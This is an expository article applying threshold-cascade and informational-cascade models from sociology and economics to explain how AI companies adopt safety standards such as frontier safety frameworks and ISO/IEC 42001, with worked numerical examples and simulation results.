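# Threshold cascades in the adoption of AI safety standards

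## What safety standards are and why companies watch one another before adopting them

A threshold cascade is a series of adoptions in which each new adopter brings others to the point of adopting too. Sociologists and economists use the idea to explain why a practice can stay with a handful of organisations for years and then spread through a whole sector, or stop halfway. One case is AI safety standards, which are published rules for finding and limiting the harm that AI systems could do. Since 2023, some AI companies have adopted them early, some late and some not at all. A company that is still deciding will consider both the merits of the rules and who has already adopted them.

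### What counts as a standard

*Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular from the White House budget office (OMB) to US agencies, defines a standard broadly as a set of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard can cover a product, a production method or management system practices, but the definition excludes institutional codes of ethics. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), gives a narrower definition that requires a document to be agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body.

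Much of what people call an AI safety standard would fail the narrower test because a single company often wrote it for its own use. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) accepts that standards from outside the formal system can be valid for their purpose, though they lack its disciplines. OMB's list of those disciplines includes open participation, a balance of interests and a process for appeals. These matter for adoption as well as for quality, because a company considering a standard from an open committee knows that its rivals could have had a say in it, an assurance it lacks with a competitor's in-house policy.

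Standards also differ in what they do for the adopter. A compatibility standard, which HZN's *Types of standards* lists as an interface standard, sets requirements for the points where products connect, such as a plug and socket. It is worth little to a company that adopts it alone. *Types of standards*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a product safety standard as one concerned with the safety of a product for people and the environment. A guard on a saw protects the user's fingers whether or not other manufacturers fit one. A management standard sets rules for how an organisation handles risk, including who is responsible, what they must assess and how often they review it. Its benefits are the hardest to observe, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company had a good year through sound risk management or luck.

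In AI, five sorts of document do the work of safety standards:

- Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out how it will test for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards the results will trigger.
- Codes of practice recommend ways of working, and the main one in AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake, among other things, to sort systemic risks into measurable tiers.
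- ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, specifies what an organisation's system for managing AI must contain.
- NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards institute, is a voluntary guide that divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.
- Public pledges are short promises that companies make together, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

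All of these most resemble management standards. Frontier safety frameworks also resemble product standards because they cover tests on particular models before release, but a company can use its own framework without a competitor's, whereas a plug needs a matching socket.

### What it means to adopt one

A company may adopt a standard by choice, because a customer's contract requires it, or because the law does. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022) explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade treats standards as voluntary and reserves the term "technical regulation" for mandatory rules. The US Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their purchasing and regulations wherever that is lawful and practical, so a voluntary standard can become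 a condition of sale for a supplier.

Frontier safety frameworks have gone from voluntary to legally required in one place, California. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Anyone counting adopters in 2026 therefore has to separate the companies that adopted a framework voluntarily from those that were legally required to.

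Adoption also comes in degrees, and signing a pledge is the easiest form. Twenty companies have agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, sixteen of them at the Seoul summit and four later, yet METR found only twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the twelve define levels of model ability that would call for new safeguards, and eight give conditions for halting development.

Certification requires more of a company. ISO defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Separate certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers' competence. An organisation can audit itself, but it can be certified only after an audit by an independent third party, and only against a document that contains requirements rather than just advice, according to ISO's *What's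 the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so organisations can be certified against it. Its certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and cover the organisation's processes rather than any particular AI system, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under European law, companies that follow certain European standards are presumed to comply, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of those standards.

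Adopting a standard in practice means that staff run the tests and managers hold back a model that fails. Outsiders can see this far less easily than they can see a signature or a certificate. Companies that watch one another mostly see the signatures and certificates, so a standard could in principle be formally adopted across a sector while changing little about how its companies work.

### Four reasons to wait for others

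*Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) reviews why one organisation's adoption of an innovation puts pressure on the next. The paper covers innovations of all sorts, but the reasons also apply to safety standards, and a little arithmetic shows how each one works.

A hypothetical company has ten competitors. Adopting a safety standard would cost it 100 units of currency and, if the standard works, save it 200 by preventing accidents. The company's own staff estimate a one-in-five chance that the standard works, so the expected saving is 40. Based on that estimate alone, the company would expect to lose 60 by adopting the standard, and so decides against it.

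Shared technical benefits can close the gap. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson give the example of a communication standard, which becomes more useful to each adopter as more organisations use it. For a safety standard, the benefit would more likely be common test methods, or auditors who already know the rules. If each earlier adopter makes the standard worth another 35 to the company, it takes two earlier adopters, adding 70 together, to close the gap.

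Fear of losing ground to rivals can push a company to adopt a standard. As more competitors adopt, a company that stays out runs a greater risk of falling well behind the average if the standard succeeds. Suppose each adopter puts 16 units of the company's profit at risk. With four adopters, the total reaches 64, and the company loses more by staying out than by joining. With safety rules, the same fear can also discourage adoption, because a company that delays a product for testing may lose sales to rivals that skip the tests. That loss shrinks as more rivals adopt. In both cases, the company waits until a certain number of others have adopted.

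A practice tends to gain legitimacy suddenly. It seems more normal as more organisations adopt it, especially reputable ones, until organisations without it look odd to the people they depend on. Suppose customers and regulators pay no attention until six of the ten competitors have adopted, and after that staying out costs the company 80 in lost contracts and closer scrutiny. The company is then unaffected by the first five adoptions but adopts after the sixth.

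The remaining reason companies watch one another is to learn whether the standard works. A company may take the number of adopters as a sign that they know something it does not. Suppose it believes that a competitor is twice as likely to adopt a standard that works as one that does not. Each adoption it sees should then double its odds that the standard works. If those odds start at 1 to 4, they rise to 1 to 2 after the first adoption, 1 to 1 after the second, and 2 to 1 after the third. At 1 to 1, the expected saving is 100, which only equals the cost. At 2 to 1, it is 133, so the company adopts. The doubling is justified only if the competitors decided independently, because three adoptions by companies that copied one another are hardly more evidence than one.

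Real companies face several of these pressures at once, so it takes fewer earlier adopters to persuade them to adopt. Under all four pressures, a single earlier adopter raises the expected saving to 67, adds 35 in technical benefits and puts 16 at risk. The total of 118 exceeds the cost of 100.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson cite Richard Rumelt's 1974 study of the multidivisional structure, in which a firm splits into largely self-running divisions, as evidence that organisations behave this way. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the firms that adopted the structure tended to be diversified ones, whose administrative problems it was meant to solve. After that, the link between diversification and adoption disappeared. Later researchers found the same two stages for other innovations. This pattern suggests that late adopters had some reason other than the original problem, but it doesn't by itself show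 whether that reason was legitimacy, rivalry or something else.

### Thresholds, cascades and tipping points

Each calculation produced a threshold, which is the number or share of other companies that must have adopted before a given company adopts. Thresholds differ because companies have different costs and expect different gains. If the invented company's cost had been 30, its threshold would have been zero, and it would have adopted even if no other company had.

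Companies with a threshold of zero start the process by adopting the standard before anyone else has. Their adoptions may meet other companies' thresholds, leading those companies to adopt and possibly prompting more to follow, in a sequence called a cascade. The cascade stops when too few companies have adopted to meet the threshold of any that remain. The share that has adopted by then is the final adoption level, which can be well below 100 percent. A tipping point is a level of adoption beyond which adoption continues without a further outside push, such as a law, a subsidy or a large customer's demand. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the best-known version of this model in 1978.

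Which organisations adopt a standard can matter as much as how many do. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson report that the most common finding on reputation is that lower-reputation organisations imitate higher-reputation ones, a trickle-down pattern. Simply counting adopters would miss this pattern because it treats them all alike.

### Weak evidence

The learning calculation depended on the company being unsure of its estimate of one chance in five. If that estimate had instead come from records of ten thousand similar cases, the company would still face a risk, but it would know the odds. Three competitors' decisions would then barely change the estimate, and if learning were the only reason to follow others, the company would stay out however many joined.

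Rosenkopf and Abrahamson distinguish uncertainty from ambiguity. Under uncertainty, as they use the word, a decision-maker knows the options, the possible outcomes of each and the probability of every outcome. Under ambiguity, at least one of these is unclear. They borrow three kinds of ambiguity from the management scholar Frances Milliken, and all three could apply to a company considering a frontier safety framework. The company may not know what its models will be able to do in two years, what those abilities would mean for its business, or whether the tests in the framework would help. Bandwagon models like theirs represent ambiguity as a number, the weight a company gives to others' adoption when it cannot judge the benefits itself.

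Evidence is weak when it is too thin or unclear for a company to judge a standard's benefits without looking at what others do. A standard with weak evidence may still be good, but wide adoption does not show that it is. Quality circles, small groups of workers who met to solve production problems, spread widely through American firms in the 1980s, yet Rosenkopf and Abrahamson call their value equivocal at best. For some AI standards, even the number of adopters is hard to determine. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

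Does weak evidence about a safety standard's benefits make its final adoption level unpredictable, so that two similar sectors could end up with very different levels? And can anyone identify the early movers in advance? Both questions matter to anyone who wants a standard to spread or wants to know whether it will. An early mover is a company that adopts before most others for any reason, including a contract or a law. A low-threshold company is one that needs few or no others to adopt first, whether or not it has adopted yet. Anyone can identify the early movers once a standard has begun to spread, but someone hoping to start a cascade would need to find the low-threshold companies before they adopt.

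## How a threshold cascade starts, spreads and stops

A company willing to adopt a safety standard first can set off adoption across a whole sector only if a second company is ready to follow it, a third is ready to follow those two, and so on. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) used a model of this process to calculate how many people end up taking part in something, given their initial thresholds. His main example was a riot, because the risk of arrest falls as more people join, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting, migration and the spread of innovations too. In the model, each person either joins or stays out.

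### One missing person in a crowd of a hundred

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

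Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2. The first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining, so the riot ends there. Ninety-nine of the hundred people are the same in both crowds. He suggested that newspapers would still report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He warned against inferring people's preferences from what their group ends up doing. Similarly, when only one company in a sector has adopted a standard, the others may be hostile to it, or they may be ready to join once one more company does.

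### The update rule and the level where it stops

For large groups it is easier to work with shares than with individuals. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. This is the cumulative threshold distribution. If 60 percent of a group has joined by now, then the people taking part in the next round are exactly those with thresholds of 60 percent or lower. Writing r(t) for the share that has joined after t rounds gives Granovetter's update rule:

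r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when a round adds nobody, at a level where r = F(r). On a graph, this is where the curve of F meets the 45-degree diagonal. A cascade that starts with no adopters stops at the lowest such level.

This example uses a threshold distribution analysed in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026). Suppose that 10 percent of the companies in a large sector will adopt a standard whatever the others do, and that the thresholds of the rest form a symmetrical hump centred on 50 percent. If a share r of companies has adopted in one round, the share in the next is F(r) = 0.1 + 0.9(3r² − 2r³). Adoption starts at 10 percent, rises to 12.5 percent in the next round, then to 13.9 and 14.7, and continues in ever smaller steps until it stops at 16.7 percent, or one company in six.

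The equation r = F(r) has two more solutions here, at one-third and at 100 percent. A level is stable, meaning that adoption returns to it after a small disturbance, if the slope of F there is below 1, and unstable if the slope is above 1 (Fontanari, 2026, *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*). At one-sixth the slope is 0.75, so four extra adopters raise the number of willing companies by only three. If a temporary subsidy brings in those four, then once it ends and companies are free to leave, the number of extra adopters falls to three, then to about two, and eventually to zero. At one-third, the sector's tipping point, the slope is 1.2, so five extra adopters make six more companies willing, and adoption climbs to 100 percent without further help.

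The size of the committed group has an even more abrupt effect. With 11 percent of companies committed instead of 10, adoption stops at 22 percent, but with 12 percent committed, every company adopts. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that adoption can no longer stop at a low level once the committed share passes one-ninth, or 11.1 percent.

Granovetter found the same kind of jump by changing how widely thresholds differ. He modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to almost 100 when the standard deviation is near 12.2. After that, the number of rioters falls slowly towards 50, because with a very wide spread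 about half of the people have thresholds below 0 and the other half have thresholds above 100.

The jump depends on whether the curve of F dips below the diagonal early on. At a standard deviation of 12.2, about two people in the hundred will riot unprompted, and the curve dips just below the diagonal at around six rioters, which is enough to stop the cascade. At 12.3, the curve stays just above the diagonal, and the cascade continues until nearly everyone has joined. Granovetter conceded that he could offer no obvious sociological reason why so slight a change should matter so much. It might correspond to a few people wandering into or out of the square, which no observer would think to blame for the riot.

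### A sector of twelve companies

Many sectors have too few companies for a smooth curve. Suppose twelve companies have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11. The company with threshold 0 adopts, the company with threshold 1 follows, and the cascade continues until all twelve have adopted. If the company with threshold 2 becomes slightly more cautious and waits for three adopters, the cascade stops at two, because every remaining company needs at least three. If the company with threshold 6 moves to 7 instead, the cascade stops at six.

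| Thresholds of the twelve companies | Average threshold | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 5.50 | 12 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 5.58 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 5.58 | 6 |

The two altered sectors have the same average threshold, 1.5 percent higher than in the original sector, yet one ends at 17 percent adoption and the other at 50 percent. A survey of the companies' willingness to adopt would barely distinguish the sectors.

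*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach everybody. At every level L, starting from zero, more than L members of the group must have thresholds of L or lower. In the paper's extreme case, everyone has a threshold of 1. Twelve such companies would be far more willing to adopt the standard than the twelve in the table, but none ever would, because each would be waiting for another to go first.

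In the sector where adoption stops at two companies, full adoption would also be stable. If all twelve companies had adopted, each would see eleven others and none would regret it. The distinction between the levels that are stable and the level a group actually reaches dates to the 1970s, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature. The game theorist Thomas Schelling looked for every level at which a group could remain stable and found that there may be several. Granovetter asked which of them a group would reach if it started from zero.

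One more adopter is also enough to take the sector from two adopters to twelve. If a customer's contract brings in any one of the remaining ten companies, the three adopters satisfy the companies with threshold 3, and the rest follow. A wider gap in the thresholds takes more extra adopters to bridge. If the companies with thresholds 2 and 3 had both moved to 4, one extra adopter would bring in no others, but two would bring in the whole sector. Somebody who wants a standard to spread would therefore benefit from knowing where the gaps are, which requires knowing individual companies' thresholds rather than the average.

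Real sectors do not have exactly one company at each threshold. Suppose instead that each of the twelve companies has a threshold picked at random from 0 to 11. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) uses an old parking puzzle to calculate the chance of full adoption. In the puzzle, n drivers enter a street with n spaces. Each has a favourite space and, if it is taken, parks in the next free one further along. Everyone finds a space in (n+1)^(n−1) of the n^n possible lists of favourites, and the same lists, read as thresholds, let a cascade reach every company. For twelve companies, the chance of full adoption is 20 percent. In another 35 percent of such sectors, no company has threshold 0, so the cascade never starts. In the remaining 45 percent, it starts but stops before every company adopts.

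Granovetter had made a similar calculation for crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 percent. In 37 percent of those crowds nobody starts a riot, and in another 14 percent one person starts and nobody follows. In a crowd that matched the city exactly, everyone would riot. Two cities with the same mix of people could therefore have very different histories of rioting purely because of who happened to be in each crowd.

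The size of a cascade is uncertain even when one company is sure to adopt first. Fontanari's first paper of 2026 gives the exact probability that a cascade with one committed starter ends at any given size. Suppose there is one starter among twelve companies, and each of the other eleven is equally likely to need any number of adopters from 1 to 12, where 12 means that it never adopts. The starter remains alone 38 percent of the time. Adoption ends at two companies 15 percent of the time and reaches all twelve 8 percent of the time. It ends at between three and eleven companies about 38 percent of the time, and no single size in that range is more likely than 9 percent.

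Under the same assumptions, Ishikawa and Fontanari's result implies that the chance of full adoption equals the share of companies committed from the start. With twelve companies, the chance is one in twelve with one starter, one in four with three, and one in two with six.

Low thresholds alone don't guarantee a cascade, even in very large groups. For many distributions, thresholds that are all low enough to permit a cascade of a certain size will still usually leave a gap that stops it before it reaches that size. Fontanari's November paper corrects his June 2026 argument that the order of recruitment stops mattering as a group grows, so that a cascade would go through whenever enough people had sufficiently low thresholds.

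Every company in these examples knows exactly how many others it wants to see adopt the standard before it does, and acts accordingly. The final adoption level is still unpredictable because similar sectors can end up at different levels due to small differences in their member companies. Any effect of weak evidence would be in addition to this already considerable variation.

### When people sometimes act against their thresholds

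In Granovetter's model, people join at the moment the group reaches their threshold. Companies are less exact. A new chief executive may like a standard that the last one disliked, or a board may run out of time before discussing it. Macy and Evtushenko used simulations to test whether such accidents make the outcome harder to forecast, as one would expect.

They replaced the fixed threshold with a probability. At each step, a person with threshold T takes part with probability

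p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where L is the percentage of the group that took part in the previous step and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With a very large m the rule becomes Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko mostly used m = 0.2. A person whose threshold the group has exactly reached then joins with probability 50 percent. Someone who is 10 percentage points short of their threshold joins with probability 12 percent, and someone 20 points short with probability 2 percent. Averaged over all distances from the threshold, people depart from Granovetter's rule about 3 percent of the time. They can also drop out again. Otherwise everyone would join sooner or later by accident and the result would be trivial.

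For their main test, Macy and Evtushenko used the point where Granovetter had found his jump, with thresholds averaging 25 percent of the group and a standard deviation of 12.2 percent. They drew 100 groups at random from this distribution and let everyone in a group reconsider at every step. They ran the test with and without randomness, for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. They measured unpredictability as the standard deviation of the share taking part across the 100 groups.

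| Group size | Average share taking part, fixed thresholds | Spread among groups, fixed thresholds | Spread among groups, with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 27 points | 21 points after 100 steps |
| 100 | 25% | 42 points | Near zero within 25 steps |
| 1,000 | 26% | 41 points | Zero within 10 steps |

With fixed thresholds, the cascade reached nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups of 100 and failed in the rest, so hardly any group ended near the average. With a little randomness, all the groups of 100 and of 1,000 reached full participation, which made their outcome predictable. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

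Randomness helps large groups get past gaps in their thresholds. When a cascade stalls, participation is only slightly below some people's thresholds, and in a large group a few of them will join by accident at any given step. This raises participation, and people who were waiting for the new level then join in the ordinary way. Macy and Evtushenko checked that the accidents were responsible, and not the smoothness of their formula, by using a sharp threshold with a flat 3 percent chance of error, and the groups of 100 again became predictable.

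Small groups have two disadvantages. Their gaps are wider, since one missing person leaves a gap of 10 percentage points in a group of ten but only a tenth of a point in a group of 1,000. They also have fewer people who might join by accident and close a gap. If everyone is 20 points short of their threshold, about 18 people in a group of 1,000 will join by accident at any one step, while in a group of ten, nobody will join in five steps out of six.

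The finding about large groups holds only near the jump, where fixed thresholds make the outcome a matter of luck. Macy and Evtushenko also tried groups of 100 with weaker interest, which reliably fail under fixed thresholds because too few people are willing to start. Randomness made some of these groups succeed, so their outcomes became less predictable. Randomness never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that an unexpected failure probably reflects who was in the group, while an unexpected success is more likely to come from somebody acting out of character.

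For safety standards, the assumption that everyone reconsiders at every step may be the most important part of the design. A crowd in a square can reconsider every minute, but a company might review its safety policy once a year, so a hundred steps would take a century. A company that is 20 points short of its threshold has an 84 percent chance of adopting by accident at least once in a hundred decisions, but only a 5 percent chance in three. In the groups of ten, randomness did not bring the spread below its level under fixed thresholds, and so did not improve predictability, until about step 75.

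Macy and Evtushenko acknowledge that Granovetter's original conclusion still applies to small groups with short time horizons, which is a fair description of the frontier developers. The thousands of organisations that might seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 are closer to a large group if they watch the whole sector, although they too decide rarely.

One difference has the opposite effect. People in the simulation can freely drop out at the next step, whereas a company that has published a safety policy would find it awkward to withdraw it a year later. If an accidental adoption lasts, it is enough to start a cascade in a sector that is one adopter short. How often companies act against their own thresholds is also unknown. Macy and Evtushenko chose their value of m to test the model rather than estimating it from observed behaviour.

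### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, every adopter counts equally. Granovetter recognized that people give some adopters more weight than others, and worked through an example in which friends count double. A man with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100 where 48 have rioted, so he would stay out if everyone counted equally. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have rioted. Counting his friends double changes the share from 48 out of 100 to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins.

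The same weighting can keep a cascade going or stop it among twelve companies. In the sector where adoption stops at two companies, suppose the market leader has adopted and one company with threshold 3 counts it twice. That company counts three adopters instead of two, so it adopts, which leads all the others to adopt. In the sector with thresholds 0 to 11, if the company with threshold 1 ignores the small firm that adopted first, no other company adopts.

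Granovetter's simulations suggest that friendships more often hinder a cascade than help it when the cascade depends on an unbroken chain of people joining. Once he added friendships to his crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most frequent outcome in most versions was a single rioter instead of 100. In the crowd where nobody had a threshold of 1, friendships seldom raised the total above five or ten. Who watches whom therefore matters when looking for early movers.

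Thresholds also change. Granovetter treated them as belonging to a situation rather than a person, so the arrival of a large police force could change everyone's threshold during a riot. An accident at an AI company, or a cheaper way to run the required tests, might do the same for a standard. If every threshold falls by one in the sector that stops at six, two more companies become willing to adopt once six others have, and the cascade runs to twelve. If every threshold rises by one in the sector with thresholds 0 to 11, no company is willing to go first and adoption never starts. Ambiguity about a standard's benefits can be a cause of low thresholds.

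A change in the size of the sector can have a similar effect on companies that watch the share of adopters instead of the number. If six of twelve companies have adopted, the share is 50 percent. If twelve new companies enter and none adopts, the share falls to 25 percent, and a company waiting for 60 percent is further from its threshold even though nobody has withdrawn.

Granovetter set aside the question of where thresholds come from. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) criticises later users of the model for the same omission. It adds that they often assume thresholds follow a bell curve, which usually leads the model to predict that either nobody or everybody will act, an outcome that is rarely realistic.

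Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt. He reported one trial of this method, a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then forecast adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. However, the result is less impressive because Dozier could not have measured some of those characteristics before the women began to adopt.

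The threshold model allows only two states, adopted or not adopted, but companies adopt AI safety standards in stages, from signing a pledge to holding back an AI model that fails its tests. The stages differ in what they require of a company, so a company has a different threshold for each. If companies respond to one another's signatures, signing can spread through a whole sector while testing stalls at two or three companies.

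Granovetter noted that people who adopt something privately don't influence those waiting to see others adopt. In the sector with thresholds 0 to 11, the company with threshold 0 might run every test the standard requires and tell nobody. The company with threshold 1 would then see no adopters, so all eleven remaining companies would keep waiting.

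## What weak evidence does to a cascade

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Two later models start from a company's doubts about whether a practice is worth having, and they predict different effects as those doubts grow. In the bandwagon model, which the management scholars Eric Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf published in 1993, greater doubt lowers thresholds, so more companies adopt the practice. In the informational cascade, which economists described in two separate papers in 1992, greater doubt makes a sector almost as likely to reject a good standard as to adopt it.

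### Ambiguity as the weight given to other adopters

A company in the bandwagon model starts with its own estimate of the profit from adopting, I. It then adds something for every company that has already adopted:

B = I + A × n

Here n is the number of adopters and A is ambiguity, the weight from 0 to 1 that a company gives to others' adoption. A company adopts when B is above zero, so one that expects a profit has a threshold of zero. A company that expects a loss has a threshold of |I|/A, the value of n at which B is zero, and adopts only when n exceeds it.

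Suppose a company expects to lose 1 by adopting a standard. Its opinion of the standard stays the same, but the number of adopters it needs to see falls as ambiguity rises, from at least 21 at an ambiguity of 0.05 to 6 at 0.2 and 3 at 0.4.

Doubling A halves every threshold above zero and leaves thresholds of zero unchanged, so ambiguity can help a cascade spread a long way. But ambiguity can't start a cascade, because if no company in the sector expects a profit, n stays at zero and so does A × n, even with A at its maximum.

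### Twenty organisations and an unprofitable practice

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson extended the model in 1999 and simulated it for 20 organisations. They drew the organisations' estimates of profit from a bell curve with an average of −1, so most organisations expected a loss. They drew adopters' actual profits from the same curve, so the practice was unprofitable on average. They ran the simulation 500 times for each combination of settings and averaged the share of organisations that imitated earlier adopters.

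When the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.75, few organisations imitated the early adopters if ambiguity was 0.05 or less, and most did if it was high. The share imitating them rose steeply in between.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson report only the averages, which could hide the kind of all-or-nothing split that Macy and Evtushenko found with fixed thresholds. They therefore do not show directly that outcomes are unpredictable in the middle range. For the simplest version of their model, where every adopter counts equally, the exact chances follow from the equation and the bell curve:

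| Ambiguity | Adopters a company expecting a loss of 1 needs to see | Sectors ending with 0 to 6 adopters | Sectors ending with 7 to 20 adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | More than 20 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.1 | More than 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.2 | More than 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.4 | More than 2.5 | 17% | 83% |
| 1 | More than 1 | 15% | 85% |

When ambiguity is 0.2 or higher, almost every sector that gets past six adopters ends with all twenty. Average adoption at 0.2 is about 69 percent, but hardly any sector ends near that figure. A forecaster who knew the exact ambiguity, average estimate and spread of estimates, and who predicted full adoption, would still be wrong about a third of the time. At 0.1 the results are more scattered, and no final number of adopters is more than 18 percent likely.

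When adoption fails at high ambiguity, it is nearly always because it never started. In 15 percent of sectors, none of the twenty companies expects a profit. Once at least one company has adopted on its own judgement, the chance of full adoption is 80 percent at an ambiguity of 0.2 and 98 percent at 0.4. Very weak evidence therefore makes the final level of adoption easier to forecast, provided the forecaster knows that at least one company is willing to adopt first.

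Companies also need to disagree, because weak evidence will not produce a cascade if it leads them all to the same gloomy conclusion. At an ambiguity of 0.2, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson found no bandwagons when the standard deviation of the companies' estimates was below about 0.4. At a standard deviation of 0.4, only 12 percent of sectors contain even one company that expects a profit. As in Granovetter's crowds, slightly wider disagreement produced many more imitators, but the number fell again when the standard deviation exceeded about 1.0.

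### Reputation and late news

The 1999 paper also replaced the count of adopters with the sum of their reputations, in which an average organisation counts as 1. At an ambiguity of 0.2, four adopters with reputations of 1.5 (a sum of 6) would persuade the company that expects to lose 1, but it would take eleven with reputations of 0.5. At an ambiguity of 0.8, one well-regarded adopter or three poorly regarded ones would be enough, and either number is easy to reach. At 0.05 it would take 14 or 41, so in a sector of twenty the cascade would probably fail either way.

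In the simulations too, differences in reputation affected how far the practice spread only when ambiguity was moderate. Larger differences increased adoption if the best-regarded organisations were the keenest to adopt, and reduced it if the least-regarded were. Adoption was high regardless of these differences once ambiguity reached 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson then let the organisations learn how earlier adopters had fared, after a delay of one to six rounds. They added the adopters' average profit, multiplied by (1 − A), to the equation, so an organisation that relies heavily on the number of adopters gives little weight to their results. Adopters lost 1 on average. At an ambiguity (A) of 0.2, this lowers a company's assessment by 0.8, and a company expecting a loss of 1 now needs more than nine adopters instead of more than five. At 0.6, its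 threshold rises only from 1.7 to 2.3, which a cascade already under way will soon pass. At 0.05, it rises from 20 to 39, but the company would not have adopted anyway.

The length of the delay mattered only when ambiguity was between about 0.10 and 0.60. In that range, longer delays gave more organisations time to adopt the unprofitable practice before the losses became known. Across 5,000 randomly chosen settings for each direction of influence, every extra round of delay added one to two percentage points to the share of imitators.

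A safety standard that works would reverse this effect. If adopters gained 1 on average and ambiguity were 0.2, that company's threshold would fall from 5 to 1 under the same equation once the results came out, so a delay in the results would slow adoption. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson did not simulate that case.

The simulation's cut-off points don't transfer directly to real sectors. Each adopter adds a fixed amount of pressure, so a sector of 200 companies could generate ten times as much pressure as a sector of 20 at the same ambiguity. The simulation has only 20 organisations partly because, with far more, nearly every run would have ended in full adoption. The simulated organisations also cannot abandon the practice, and they all have the same ambiguity, which stays fixed as the practice spreads. In reality, early adoption may produce evidence that reduces the ambiguity.

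Other features of a sector may matter more than ambiguity does. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf added communication networks to the model in *Social Network Effects on the Extent of Innovation Diffusion* (1997) and proposed that small quirks in who hears from whom can greatly change how far an innovation spreads. In *Individual and organizational conditions for the emergence and evolution of bandwagons* (2015), Secchi and Gullekson simulated employees within one organisation rather than organisations in a sector. They found that wide adoption depended more on the organisation's size, conformity and interaction among staff than on ambiguity. The ambiguity they modelled concerned social relationships rather than the profits from a practice, so their result challenges the 1999 findings only indirectly.

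### When refusals count as evidence

In the bandwagon model, companies respond only to the number of rivals that have adopted. In an informational cascade, they also treat a refusal to adopt as evidence, which is the main reason the two models give different results.

Suppose that a standard is equally likely to work or not, and that adopting it costs half of what a working standard is worth. A company will adopt if it thinks the standard is more likely than not to work. Each company privately assesses the standard and is right with probability p, which is greater than one half. The companies decide one at a time in a fixed order, and each can see whether the earlier ones adopted, but not what their assessments found. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how such a series of decisions unfolds in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

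The first company to decide has only its own assessment, so it follows that. The second company can infer that assessment from the first company's decision. It makes the same decision if its own assessment agrees, and chooses at random if the two conflict, because they cancel out.

If the first two companies adopt the standard, the third knows that the first had a favourable assessment and that the second probably did. If p is 0.7, the odds that the standard works are then about 3 to 1. An unfavourable assessment would reduce them only to 1.3 to 1, so the third company adopts regardless of its own assessment. Its decision therefore reveals nothing about that assessment, and every later company is in the same position. If the first two companies refuse instead, no later company adopts. This is an informational cascade, a sequence in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information.

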